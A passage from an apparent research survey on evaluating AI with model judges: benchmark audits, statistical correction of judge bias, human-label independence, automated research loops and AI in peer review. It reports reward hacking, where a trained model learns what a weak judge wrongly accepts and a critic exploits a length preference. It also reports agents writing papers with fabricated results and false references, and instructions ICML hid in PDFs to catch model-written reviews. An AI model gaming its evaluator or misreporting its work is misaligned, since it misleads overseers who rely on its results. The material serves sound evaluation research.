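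For model judges, the effect depended on the model. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. Adding more model judges did not significantly help. When copies of similar judges discussed a case, those in the minority switched to the majority's answer more often when they were right than when they were wrong. The pattern reversed in more diverse groups.

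A critic can also protect a judge from a model that is learning to fool it. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and rewarded it whenever a weaker, unchanging Gemini judge accepted its answer. The rewards kept rising, but the answers eventually got worse because the model had learned what the judge would wrongly accept. When the same model also learned to criticise the answers, the judge stayed accurate for much longer. Peak accuracy was 74.7% with the critic, 72.6% without it and 77.3% when the reward came from the true answers.

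In early runs without a word limit, the critic wrote increasingly long critiques and won almost every case, because the judge favoured long arguments. A limit of 150 words solved this but left the critic less room to explain real errors. Kenton and colleagues think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge by default. They could measure all this only because they had the correct answers, which they had kept out of the training.

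### Errors in tests that people wrote

Models have also found many errors in benchmarks that people wrote, including contradictions within the benchmark itself. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* describes an auditing system that compares a task's instructions with its reference solution. In one biology task, the instructions asked for a comparison of gene activity between patients and controls, but the reference program also adjusted for sex, which the instructions never mentioned. A solver who followed the instructions could get a different answer and lose marks. Experts had separately revised 17 of the tasks, and between them the models detected, at least in part, every issue the experts fixed except an ambiguous definition of "frequency ratio". Elasky and colleagues found similar mismatches in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, when they read their debate transcripts.

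Researchers find other errors by checking questions where models keep disagreeing with the answer key. In four statistics exams, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked every multiple-choice question that at most one model had answered correctly. It used the original exam materials to confirm two wrong keys in a high-school exam. The remaining questions were hard, or depended on an image or on another question.

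*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land, 2026) uses a statistical model to flag suspicious items. Of the flagged items, 81% were mislabelled or subjective. So were 3% of the unflagged items, which shows how much the method misses. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025), OpenAI's o1 reviewed 100 grade-school mathematics questions and was right about 98% of those it called invalid, but that figure doesn't show how many invalid questions it missed. Nearly all the faults were in the automatic grading, and only about one of the 100 questions had a wrong answer key.

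The best-known audit used outside evidence to check Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very hard questions written by experts. In 2025, FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for scientific research, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions. An agent called Crow searched the scientific literature, and independent experts also took part (Ríos, 2025, *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*). Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the other 20% depended on interpretation. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later ran its own checks and put the error rate at 18%.

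The way the exam selected its questions helps explain such high rates. It admitted only questions that leading models had got wrong, and The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each. Suppose people submit 1,000 questions, 50 of them with wrong answer keys, and the models' answers differ from the key on all 50 of those but on only 95 of the other 950. The exam then keeps 145 questions, and about a third of them have wrong keys, up from 5% of those submitted.

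In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam using experts and repeated solution attempts by several models. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Eight models scored 7 to 10 points higher on the new version, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions where the original problem or answer had been wrong. Those gains would also appear if the revisions had moved the key towards answers that models tend to give, but this explanation is less likely because two independent teams of experts proposed the repairs and other experts made the final decisions.

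Even research mathematicians make many such errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that the June 2026 revision of FrontierMath, a benchmark of advanced mathematics, corrected 135 problems and removed 12. According to Tech Jack Solutions, the review was AI-assisted and found about 42% of the problems faulty. Scores rose after the revision, but the rankings stayed broadly the same, according to Digital Applied (2026). A benchmark can therefore rank models sensibly even when two in five of its problems are faulty. This is another reason not to treat the contest correlations of Marro and colleagues as evidence about individual answers.

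Audits are harder to interpret when only models confirm the errors. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026) flagged 450 pairs of chatbot responses in which the human choice of the better response looked doubtful. Gemini 3.1 Pro confirmed 191 errors. At least two of three models confirmed 118, and all three confirmed only 38, so the error count depends heavily on which models decide.

In *From Small to Large* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 audited the answer keys of 612 medical questions. It had to choose its own answer before rating the key, and a second model reviewer then had to defend the key. An objection stood only if this reviewer also rejected the key. The audit flagged 125 questions, and removing them raised every model's accuracy by two to three points but barely changed the ranking.

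The most interesting cases were 94 questions on which none of the twelve tested models gave the answer in the key and at least eight agreed on a different one. The objection stood for 59 of these, and in 45 the reviewer's own answer matched the models'. The answer key may be wrong on all 45. The models and the auditor may also share outdated or mistaken medical beliefs, which making one of them defend the key would not remove. The researchers have released the flagged questions with both sets of reasons so that clinicians can decide.

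## How much outside evidence a pipeline needs

Clinicians can settle a few dozen disputed questions one by one, but a large evaluation may contain tens of thousands of verdicts, and expert time is expensive. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) cite a price of up to $500 an hour for an oncologist. A developer can instead have people label a small random sample, measure the judge's errors on it and use them to correct the judge's average score on the rest. This works well for an average score but badly for rare errors, and it fails if the people labeling the sample make the same mistakes as the judge.

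### Correcting the average

Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 answers. People then label 200 more answers drawn at random from the same source, and the judge marks those too.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 130 | 30 | 160 |
| Judge fails | 10 | 30 | 40 |
| Total | 140 | 60 | 200 |

The judge passes 80% of the labelled answers and people pass 70%, so the judge's pass rate is 10 points too high. Subtracting those 10 points from its 80% pass rate on the large set gives a corrected rate of 70%.

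Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea, which survey statisticians call the difference estimator, into a general method. Let f be the judge's verdict and Y the human label, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The estimate is

(mean of f over the N unlabelled answers) + (mean of Y − f over the n labelled ones).

On average the estimate is right however bad the judge is, because any bias in the first term appears in the second with the opposite sign. The 95% confidence interval is the estimate plus or minus

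1.96 × √(Var(f)/N + Var(Y − f)/n).

In the example, Var(f)/N is 0.16/10,000 and Var(Y − f)/n is 0.19/200, about 60 times as large. Nearly all the uncertainty comes from having only 200 labels.

| Method | Pass rate | 95% interval | Equivalent number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 80% | ±0.8 points | – |
| 200 labels alone | 70% | ±6.4 points | 200 |
| Basic correction | 70% | ±6.1 points | 217 |
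| Correction with the best weighting | 70% | ±5.6 points | 262 |

The judge alone gives by far the narrowest interval, but it is 10 points off. The labels alone give 70%, and the 10,000 verdicts help to show whether the labelled sample is typical. If the judge had passed only 76% of the large set, the labelled answers would probably be better than average, and the basic correction would lower the estimate to 66%.

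But this judge misses half of the wrong answers, so its verdicts should get less than full weight. *PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) therefore multiplies the adjustment by a number λ, chosen to make the variance as small as possible. Setting λ to 1 gives the basic correction, and setting it to 0 leaves the judge out. With the best value here, about 0.55, the 200 labels give as precise an estimate as about 262 labels would without the judge. Running the judge on a million answers instead of 10,000 would raise that number only to about 264.

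*Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) points out that the method requires a judge that is independent of the labels. If a developer adjusts the judge's prompt until the judge agrees with the 200 labels, and then uses the same labels for the correction, the judge will look more accurate than it is. The correction therefore needs labels that were not used to adjust the prompt.

### A limit on the savings

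*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that when a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's errors can cut the number of ground-truth labels needed by more than half. A developer who would need 1,000 labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with such a judge, however many verdicts it returns.

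The theorem covers right-or-wrong scores and verdicts, and labels from a random sample. It applies to every unbiased method that uses only the scores and verdicts, not the content of the questions. "No more accurate" means that the judge's verdicts are correct at least half the time, but no more often than the model's answers are. The comparison makes most sense when judging an answer is about as hard as producing it.

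Dorner and colleagues first use the Cramér–Rao bound, a general limit on the precision of unbiased estimates, to prove that the weighted correction is the best possible. With unlimited verdicts, the correction makes each label worth 1/(1 − ρ²) labels used alone, where ρ is the correlation between the verdicts and the true scores. They then prove that ρ² cannot exceed one half under the stated conditions.

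Suppose a model answers 90 of 100 questions correctly and the judge is right about 90 of the 100 answers, so the judge makes as many errors as the model. At best, the judge fails all 10 wrong answers and 10 correct ones, so half of its fail verdicts are false alarms. In that case ρ² is 0.44 and each label is worth 1.8. At worst, the judge passes everything, including all 10 wrong answers. It is still right 90% of the time, but its verdicts give no information about which answers are wrong.

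A judge that shares the model's mistakes is close to that worst case. Dorner and colleagues considered yes/no questions on which the judge makes every mistake the model makes, plus some of its own, and grades the model against its own answers. The limit then falls from 2 to 1.125, so 200 labels are worth at most 225.

High agreement with people doesn't guarantee a correct ranking. A judge that judges 95% of each model's answers correctly can still overrate one model by 5 percentage points and underrate another by 5, so without further assumptions, its raw scores can reliably rank only models more than 10 points apart.

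The savings in practice are smaller than the theorem allows. Dorner and colleagues calculated the best possible gain on MT-Bench and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. When the judge gave right-or-wrong verdicts, each label was worth less than two labels used without a judge, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MMLU it was often worth far less. They also report that the gain rarely exceeded 50% in earlier studies. In the example with 10,000 answers, the theorem doesn't apply because the judge is right 80% of the time and the model 70%, but the gain is still only 31%.

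The models in these experiments are old, but better judges do not remove the limit, because the models being evaluated also improve. The limit is higher for tasks in which checking an answer is much easier than producing one, for example because the judge has a reliable reference answer. If the judge makes one tenth as many errors as the model, the limit rises from 2 to 20. The theorem is also no argument against using a strong judge on a much weaker model.

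### Labels from another model's answers

Developers can save labels by measuring the judge's errors on one model and using the same correction for the next. If the judge also passes 80% of a second model's answers, the old correction again gives 70%. But if the judge shares more mistakes with this model and so catches only 40% of its wrong answers instead of 50%, the true pass rate is about 61%.

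Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a much worse case. On biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. These are the differences that Fiedler estimated with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 points | – |
| Judge alone | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
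| Same correction for both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Weighted correction with each model's own labels | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong result worse. Fiedler explains this with Youden's J. J is the share of right answers that a judge passes plus the share of wrong answers that it fails, minus 1. A judge that guesses has a J of 0. Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but 0.09 on Gemma's. The shared correction divides by J, so a small J magnifies any difference in how the judge treats the two models.

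Separate labels identified the right winner but exaggerated its lead. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and making weaker claims when J is low or differs between models. This does not prevent every error. On mathematics questions, J did not differ clearly between the two models, but the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when they were practically tied.

### Correcting a judge without labels

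Could a developer avoid labels altogether by estimating the judge's bias from its verdicts? Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, show that this is impossible for a common kind of bias. They consider a judge that compares answers in pairs and may favour elaborate ones. In the usual model, the probability that it prefers answer a, shown first, to answer b is

σ(θₐ − θ_b + c(xₐ − x_b) + κ),

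where σ is again the function that gives a probability, θ is an answer's quality, x is 1 for an elaborate answer and 0 for a terse one, c is the judge's taste for elaboration, and κ is its preference for whichever answer comes first.

Adding 1 to the quality of every elaborate answer and subtracting 1 from c, the judge's bonus for elaborate answers, leaves every probability the same. The verdicts are therefore equally consistent with elaborate answers being better and with the judge being biased toward them. As in the earlier argument about two worlds with the same outputs, more verdicts don't help. On 48 sets of real verdicts, the fit did not change as the researchers varied c, even with 26 times as many comparisons. A developer can, however, detect a preference for the first answer by showing the judge the same pair in both orders.

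Statistical software will still return a "debiased" score, but it does so by assuming that elaboration and quality are unrelated. With five cheap judges, on answers that the researchers had built to satisfy this assumption, the correction recovered 20 to 32 percentage points more of the five best answers. On two other datasets, SummEval and Nectar, it made the results worse. Where longer answers are better, the correction removes real differences in quality from the scores.

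Xu, Zeng and colleagues offer two solutions. The first is to test the correction on a few trusted labels and use it only if it improves agreement with them. In 6,000 decisions with at least ten labels each, no harmful correction passed this test, though the researchers caution that the true error rate could be as high as 6%. The second is to show the judge a terse and an elaborate version of the same content, so that x changes but quality doesn't. This works only if the added words are worthless to a reader, a judgement that can't be made from the verdicts.

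Limits on a judge's error rates can also help. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's failure rate together with the judge's error rates, which it allows to vary only within a set range. In the first example, the judge marked 30 of the 60 wrong answers as wrong, a rate of 50%, and this method would keep that rate between about 43% and 57%.

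Shen and colleagues calculate the limits from the same human labels that they use for the estimate, so the limits add no new evidence. They prevent implausible results when labels are scarce, but add some bias. They reduced the mean squared error by up to 9%, and by up to 30% in a version that groups answers by the judge's confidence. Limits known in advance from outside knowledge of the judge could help more, but Fiedler's biology test shows how risky it is to take them from tests on another model.

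### Errors too rare for a random sample

Suppose that 10 of the 10,000 answers give a drug dose that has since changed, as donanemab's did, and that the judge passes all ten. Each random answer has a 0.999 probability of being free of this error, so the chance that 200 random answers contain none is 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 82%. A developer would need about 3,000 labels for a 95% chance of finding at least one such error.

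The corrected pass rate would be fine either way, because ten answers change it by only 0.1 points. But a hospital can't use that rate to learn whether the assistant ever recommends an outdated dose. If the 200 labels reveal no case, the hospital can conclude only that the error probably affects fewer than 1.5% of answers.

Neither the judge nor other models that share its error can identify the ten answers. *Metric Match*, for example, estimates how closely a judge's scores follow people's scores. It draws 20 random candidate samples and picks the one in which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them over the whole dataset. People then label only that sample, which reduced the number of labels needed by 32.5%. But if all the models make the same mistake, their agreement doesn't steer the method toward the answers that contain it.

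Knowledge from outside the pipeline can make errors much easier to find. Suppose a list of drugs with recent label changes narrows the search to 100 answers, including all ten wrong ones. If a pharmacist checks a random 50 of those, the chance of finding at least one error is above 99.9%. The other 150 checks can go to the remaining 9,900 answers. To estimate the overall pass rate, the developer weights the two groups' pass rates by 1% and 99%, so that checking more of the changed drugs does not distort the average. Accident reports and user complaints can guide the sampling in the same way. All such lists have gaps, though, and errors outside them remain as hard to find as before.

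### When a human label is independent

A human label can correct an AI judge's error only if the person labeling would notice the error, and people who see the judge's verdict first often miss it.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had crowdworkers label the themes in 200 quotes about health and vaccination, with five workers per quote. Without assistance, the majority chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had suggested. When other workers saw the suggestions, the figure rose to between 81% and 87%. GPT-4's measured F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its answers were the same. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. The task is subjective, so some suggestions may have been good labels that the unassisted workers missed, but labels that GPT-4 has influenced are no longer a fair test of GPT-4.

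The same thing happens when there is a right answer. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people classified samples of dark and light cells with or without advice from a simulated AI. On the samples where the advice was wrong, people who received it made errors 32% to 35% of the time, compared with 4% for people working alone.

*The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) compared people who judged a case before seeing an AI's assessment with people who judged it afterwards. In the first experiment, 150 people read witness statements in three criminal cases and rated each defendant's probability of guilt as low, medium or high. A supposed AI system was right about two cases and wrong about the third. In the case it got wrong, 66.2% of those who judged before seeing its assessment were correct, compared with 36.8% of those who judged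 afterwards.

*How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* overstates this result by calling it blind agreement. Only 25 of the 150 people endorsed the wrong assessment. Another 67 settled on "medium", which suggests doubt more than obedience. Seeing the assessment first also helped when it was right. Of the people who saw it first, 63.2% judged both of the other cases correctly, compared with 35.1% of those who judged first. Advice from a mostly accurate judge may therefore improve the average label, but it makes labels less accurate where the judge is wrong, and the labels are supposed to reveal those errors.

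People who judge first can still be misled if they are able to change their verdicts later. When the people who had judged first saw the wrong assessment and could respond to it, the share with a correct verdict fell from 66.2% to 43.2%. A developer should therefore keep the original labels. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a project that labelled text in several languages, people saw the model's output only after making their own judgements, and an expert then reviewed the disagreements. The model had caught some cases that people had overlooked, such as an Italian remark that a dish did not look vegetarian. Showing the output last lets a project get some benefit from the model and still keep independent labels.

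Reviewers also miss some kinds of error more often than others. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants corrected 82% of the spelling errors, such as swapped digits, and about 77% of the figures from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the reporting rules. Every participant saw suggested figures, so the study cannot separate the AI's influence from the difficulty of the task. A bonus for accuracy made no difference, and people rejected fewer figures when they had to supply the correct figure themselves.

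### Experts who disagree or cannot check

Independent labels can also be wrong. In the study by Beck and colleagues, only 21% of people recognised that one figure for the company BlackBerry was correct. Recognising this required knowing two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Dorner and colleagues note that their theorem applies to crowdworkers as well as models. If the majority of a crowd is less accurate than the model under test, the crowd's labels are also noisy and need correcting.

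The correction cannot fix an error in the labels it relies on. Suppose 10 of the 140 answers that people passed in the first example are wrong, and the judge passed them too. The true pass rate in the sample is then 65%, but the corrected estimate stays at 70%. Adding more verdicts would make the estimate look more precise without correcting it.

Disagreement between experts at least warns that a result may be unreliable. If two experts give different verdicts on 20 of the 200 answers, their pass rates may differ by as much as 10 points, so a 3-point lead for one model could depend on which expert wrote the labels. Reporting the result under each expert's labels would show whether it does. Experts can disagree without either making a mistake. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* points out that people interpret the same rubric differently and revise their criteria as they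 grade. It recommends that experts only write the rubric, by deciding what information a good answer needs. Models would then look for that information in each answer, which is easier than scoring a long text.

Sometimes nobody can say whether an answer is right. An expert may still be able to check a critic's specific objection, but the correction needs a verdict on the whole answer as its label.

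### Answers that events supply

Later events can settle some questions that no expert can answer today. In a forecasting benchmark, models estimate the probability of a future event, such as a regulator approving a drug by a certain date. When the date arrives, the outcome becomes the label. No model can have learned that label in training, and no reviewer can have taken it from a model's verdict.

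A common measure of forecast accuracy is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 90% scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Suppose ten models all give a probability of about 90% to each of 100 events, and a judge finds their reasoning convincing. If only 60 of the events happen, all ten models were badly overconfident, which neither their agreement nor the judge's assessment could have revealed.

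These labels arrive late, and each one provides little information, since a forecast of 70% is compatible with either outcome. To measure how often events forecast at 70% happen, to within 2.5 percentage points, a developer would need about 1,300 independent questions. Many questions are not independent, because one election result can settle dozens of them. Someone also has to define clearly what counts as the event. Testing on past events avoids the wait, but the models' training data may include the outcomes.

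The outcomes that arrive first are not a random sample either. A developer who needs a result this year will have labels only for short-term forecasts, and forecasts about next month can be good even when forecasts about the next five years are poor.

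## Evaluation inside automated research, peer review and self-training

Some tests only score a model, but in many pipelines the verdict also decides what happens next, such as which experiment an agent builds on, which paper a conference accepts or which answers a model learns from. These pipelines therefore select for flaws that the evaluator misses.

Suppose an agent tries 1,000 changes to a weather-forecasting program. Twenty of them improve the forecasts. Another 30 only exploit a flaw in the scoring, for instance by doing well on a kind of day that is too common in the test data. The evaluator accepts all 50 and correctly rejects the other 950. It is right about 97% of the changes, yet 60% of those it accepts don't improve the forecasts. The agent then builds on all 50, and the evaluator uses the same flawed scoring to select the next batch.

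### Research loops that judge their own results

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Workflow Closure Is Not Scientific Closure in Auto-Research Systems*, distinguish workflow closure from scientific closure. A research system has workflow closure if it can go from an idea through experiments to a written and evaluated result without human help. Scientific closure requires that evaluators, constraints and users outside the system can still overturn the result. Wang and colleagues regard workflow closure as a real engineering achievement, but one that gives the system's results no scientific standing.

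One of the simplest such systems is autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released as a template. An agent edits training code, runs it, keeps the edit if the score improves and repeats. According to Wang and colleagues, such loops are prone to three failures. In *objective collapse*, one score replaces several scientific aims, so an agent may keep a method that is accurate but fragile or impossible to reproduce. In *validation collapse*, internal checks replace independent ones, for example when a model reviews its own work. In *acceptance collapse*, a finished paper or benchmark score replaces the process in which other researchers criticise, reuse and build on a result.

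The failures reinforce one another. A single score is easy to check inside the loop, and a team that trusts its internal checks has little reason to show the result to anyone else.

Wang and colleagues looked for these failures in 21 systems. They called a failure weak if the system had some remedy that fell short.

| Failure | Strong | Weak | Avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One score for many aims | 17 | 4 | 0 |
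| Internal checks for independent ones | 15 | 6 | 0 |
| Finished artefact for acceptance by a field | 19 | 2 | 0 |

Twelve of the systems, including autoresearch, failed strongly in all three ways.

These numbers depend heavily on the researchers' choices, since the researchers defined the categories, picked the systems and assigned the codes themselves, using public documents. They also placed systems that rely on laboratory work or formal proof outside the category they were auditing, which partly explains the zeros in the last column. They acknowledge that the rates do not show how common the failures are.

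Some of the audit's classifications are debatable too. It classifies AIDE, a system that can optimise its score in Kaggle data-science competitions, as a strong failure of validation, but ERA, which searches for programs that score well on public leaderboards, as a system with an external constraint. Both run programs on data that no model in the loop produced. A strong failure in the audit can therefore mean either that the evaluation was closed or that an agent optimised one real measurement for so long that it stopped being a good guide.

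### When a laboratory has the last word

Wang and colleagues contrast these systems with four in which an outside check decides whether a result stands. Robin uses several agents to search the literature and analyse data, then requires a laboratory test of each drug it proposes. It proposed ripasudil and KL001 for dry age-related macular degeneration, an eye disease, and both worked in laboratory tests. Latent-Y, which designs antibodies, also depends on laboratory results. CRISPR-GPT plans gene-editing experiments and needs an expert's approval at critical points. The fourth is a project on the mathematics of plasmas, in which the proof checker Lean verifies the proofs and a mathematician supervises the work.

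Cells won't respond to a drug just because all the agents wrongly believe it works. But the agents decide which drugs to test, and perhaps which cells to test them on, so laboratory tests can't reveal a better drug that the agents never proposed. A drug that works in a dish may still fail in patients.

Wang and colleagues accept that outside validation does not scale, and they don't ask for a laboratory test at every step. They argue that internal scores can guide the thousands of small choices, as long as an outside check comes at the points where a claim gains scientific standing. The forecasting example supports them. Testing only the 50 accepted changes on new weather data would expose the 30 worthless ones with a twentieth of the tests needed to check all 1,000. It would not recover any good change that the evaluator had wrongly rejected. And if the outside check came only after many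 rounds, the agent might have to discard most of its work.

Another objection is that a varied group of models could supply the independence. Wang and colleagues answer that models with overlapping training data can share blind spots, so their independence "must be demonstrated rather than assumed". The panel of nine judges supports this requirement, because it provided about as much information as two independent votes.

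### What a manuscript can hide

The AI Scientist, from the company Sakana AI, is the best-known automated research system. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a pipeline for the whole scientific process, from proposing ideas and running experiments to writing and reviewing the paper. Sakana AI also developed an automated reviewer to score the system's papers.

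The team submitted three of the system's papers to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference, where human reviewers provided an outside check. One paper passed the first round of peer review. But the workshop accepted 70% of submissions, so it would have accepted about two of three typical papers. None of the three met the standard of the main conference.

The audit also probably credits the workshop review to the wrong version of The AI Scientist. Wang and colleagues credit it to the first version and code the second as a strong failure on all three counts, but according to *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), the second version wrote the accepted paper. Swapping the codes would not change the totals.

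Zhang and colleagues had three agents (Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code) write 117 papers on 13 topics in computer science. An automatic reviewer from Stanford scored each paper from the manuscript alone. The three agents then reviewed every paper with access to its code and logs. Finally, two of the researchers compared each paper with its files.

| Agent that wrote the papers | Score, manuscript only | Score, with code and logs | Papers that did not match their files | Papers with false references |
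|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

The mismatches included invented results, baselines the agent never ran and settings that differed from those in the code. False references ranged from papers that don't exist to real ones with incorrect details.

The manuscript-only reviewer also scored human-written papers, averaging 5.59 for those ICLR accepted in 2025 and 5.34 for those it rejected. Claude Code's average falls between the two and, with only 39 papers, is statistically indistinguishable from either. The reviewer did rank Kimi Code last, but it rated Claude Code half a point above Codex, even though mismatches were six times as common in Claude Code's papers. That lead shrank to 0.09 points once the reviewers could see the code and logs.

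Part of the drop in scores may be due to the second review using different models and instructions. The researchers' inspection is stronger evidence, because a reported number can be checked against the saved output. They concluded that none of the 117 papers would meet a top conference's standard. The agents used models from early 2026, and current ones may fabricate less.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the automatic reviewer with human reviewers on the ICLR papers. The humans scored accepted papers 1.52 points above rejected ones, and the automatic reviewer only 0.25. This comparison is unfair to the automatic reviewer, because the human scores helped decide which papers were accepted. A second group of human reviewers would probably have shown a smaller gap too. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment at NeurIPS, another large conference,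 in which the outcome depended a lot on who reviewed the paper.

A reviewer, whether human or model, cannot tell from a manuscript alone whether a plausible number is real. A paper that reports 84.2% accuracy reads the same whether the program printed 84.2, printed 71.3 or never ran. The manuscript can also leave out failed runs or describe a method that the code does not implement. A careful reviewer can still catch totals that don't add up, a missing control or a conclusion that goes beyond the data, and can look up the references.

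*Review the Code, Not the Story* (2026) proposes that conferences start peer review from the code. The conference would generate its own summary of the work, a table matching each claim to its evidence, and a report on whether the results can be reproduced. Authors could correct misunderstandings but not polish the text. This would remove much of the advantage of good writing. However, an agent that invents results could also invent log files, so somebody has to run the code again.

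### AI in conference reviews

Many reviewers at large conferences already use AI. An earlier study estimated that models had substantially changed 6.5% to 16.9% of review text. Pangram, which sells software for detecting AI text, later analysed the reviews for ICLR 2026. It classified 21% of them, or 15,899 reviews, as fully AI-generated and found some AI involvement in over half. As a check, Pangram ran its detector on reviews from 2022 and found no fully human reviews misclassified as fully AI-generated. ICLR (2025) requires reviewers to disclose their use of language models and holds them responsible for whatever the models write.

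Bans work only partly. ICML, another leading conference, divided its 2026 reviewers between two policies. One banned language models, and the other let reviewers use them to understand a paper or polish a review, but not to judge the paper. To catch people who broke the ban, the organisers hid instructions in the PDFs for any model reading the file to include two phrases in its output. They rejected 497 papers written by reviewers whose reviews contained the phrases.

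In *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026) report results from ICML, which randomly assigned some papers and reviewers to either a ban on using LLMs in reviews or a permissive policy that allowed some uses. Pangram's detector classified 52.2% of reviews as human-written for papers under the ban and 37.0% for those under the permissive policy. In an anonymous survey, 22.5% of reviewers under the ban admitted using a model, and 36.5% of those under the permissive policy reported at least one use that it prohibited.

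The policy barely affected acceptance rates or scores. ICML accepted 27.0% of the papers it had randomly moved to the ban and 26.5% of those that stayed under the permissive policy. Their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32, respectively, on a six-point scale. Reviews under the permissive policy were about 7% longer, and the area chairs who oversaw the reviewing rated them very slightly higher.

This trial tested a policy, so it gives weaker evidence about the effect of AI itself. On 940 papers that had reviewers from both randomised groups, the average difference in score was 0.002 (95% confidence interval −0.067 to 0.071). But the share of human-written reviews differed by only 13 percentage points between the groups. If AI affected only the reviews that account for this gap, it could still have raised or lowered their scores by about half a point. If the policies changed AI use of any kind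 by 69 points, as the survey indicates, the possible effect falls to about a tenth of a point. The trial also can't show whether the decisions were correct, because nobody had an independent record of which papers deserved acceptance.

An earlier trial, at ICLR 2025, tested AI feedback on reviews that people had written. Kim and colleagues report that 27% of the reviewers who received feedback revised their reviews. The revised reviews were longer, and judges who didn't know which reviews had received feedback found the revised ones more informative.

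AAAI, an AI conference, gave each of 22,977 submissions one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which could run code and search the web. It assessed each paper in five stages and then criticised its own draft review. It cost less than $1 per paper and gave no score or recommendation.

In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated the AI reviews above the human ones on six of nine criteria. The largest difference, 0.67 points on a scale from −2 to 2, was in identifying technical errors. But respondents thought the AI reviews contained more technical errors themselves and made too much of minor issues. Among committee members, 46.6% agreed that the AI had raised a concern a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% that it had missed something a person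 would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said it had changed their evaluation of the paper.

These are opinions from people who chose to respond, and AAAI did not run a randomised trial. Still, other evidence supports the idea that models notice errors that people miss. Kim and colleagues cite an experiment in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that researchers had inserted into a paper, while GPT-4 could find some of these flaws. A model can be a useful second reader even if it can't check whether the data are real.

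The risk grows when authors can test drafts on the reviewer before submitting. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* reports that a model used at NeurIPS 2024 to check papers against the submission checklist was helpful but could be gamed. CycleResearcher automates this kind of practice by training a writing model to score well with a second model, which learned from past ICLR reviews. Its developers prohibit users from submitting the generated papers to real peer review.

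### The arithmetic of self-training

CycleResearcher is one example of a model that learns from another model's verdicts. In *Self-Improving AI Agents through Self-Play*, Chojecki (2025) describes such training generally, using three roles. A *generator* produces answers, a *verifier* scores them and an *updater* changes the generator to make high-scoring answers more likely. One model can fill all three roles.

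Let g* be the direction in which a small change to the model would raise its true capability fastest. The updater doesn't know g* and moves in the direction

g = ρg* + ξ_G + ξ_V + b.

Here ρ measures how well the verifier's scores track true quality, ξ_G and ξ_V are random noise from the generator and the verifier, and b is a consistent bias. The main theorem, which Chojecki calls the Variance Inequality, says that the model can expect to improve if

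ρ‖g*‖² > (ηL/2)(ρ²‖g*‖² + σ_G² + σ_V²).

The left side is the useful signal. On the right, η is the step size, L limits how sharply capability can curve as the model changes, and σ_G² and σ_V² are the average squared sizes of the two kinds of noise. If ‖g*‖² = 1, ρ = 0.8, ηL = 0.1, σ_G² = 4 and σ_V² = 16, the right side is 1.03, which is more than the 0.8 on the left, so the theorem gives no guarantee. Halving the step size lowers the right side to 0.52, and the condition holds.

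The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A loop that fails it may still improve, because L describes the worst case.

The theorem also assumes that the noise averages to zero and that b is negligible. Independent slips by a verifier fit this description, but a mistake that the generator and verifier share does not, because it pushes every update the same way. Chojecki's proof shows what would happen if b stayed in the equation. For small steps, the expected gain is about

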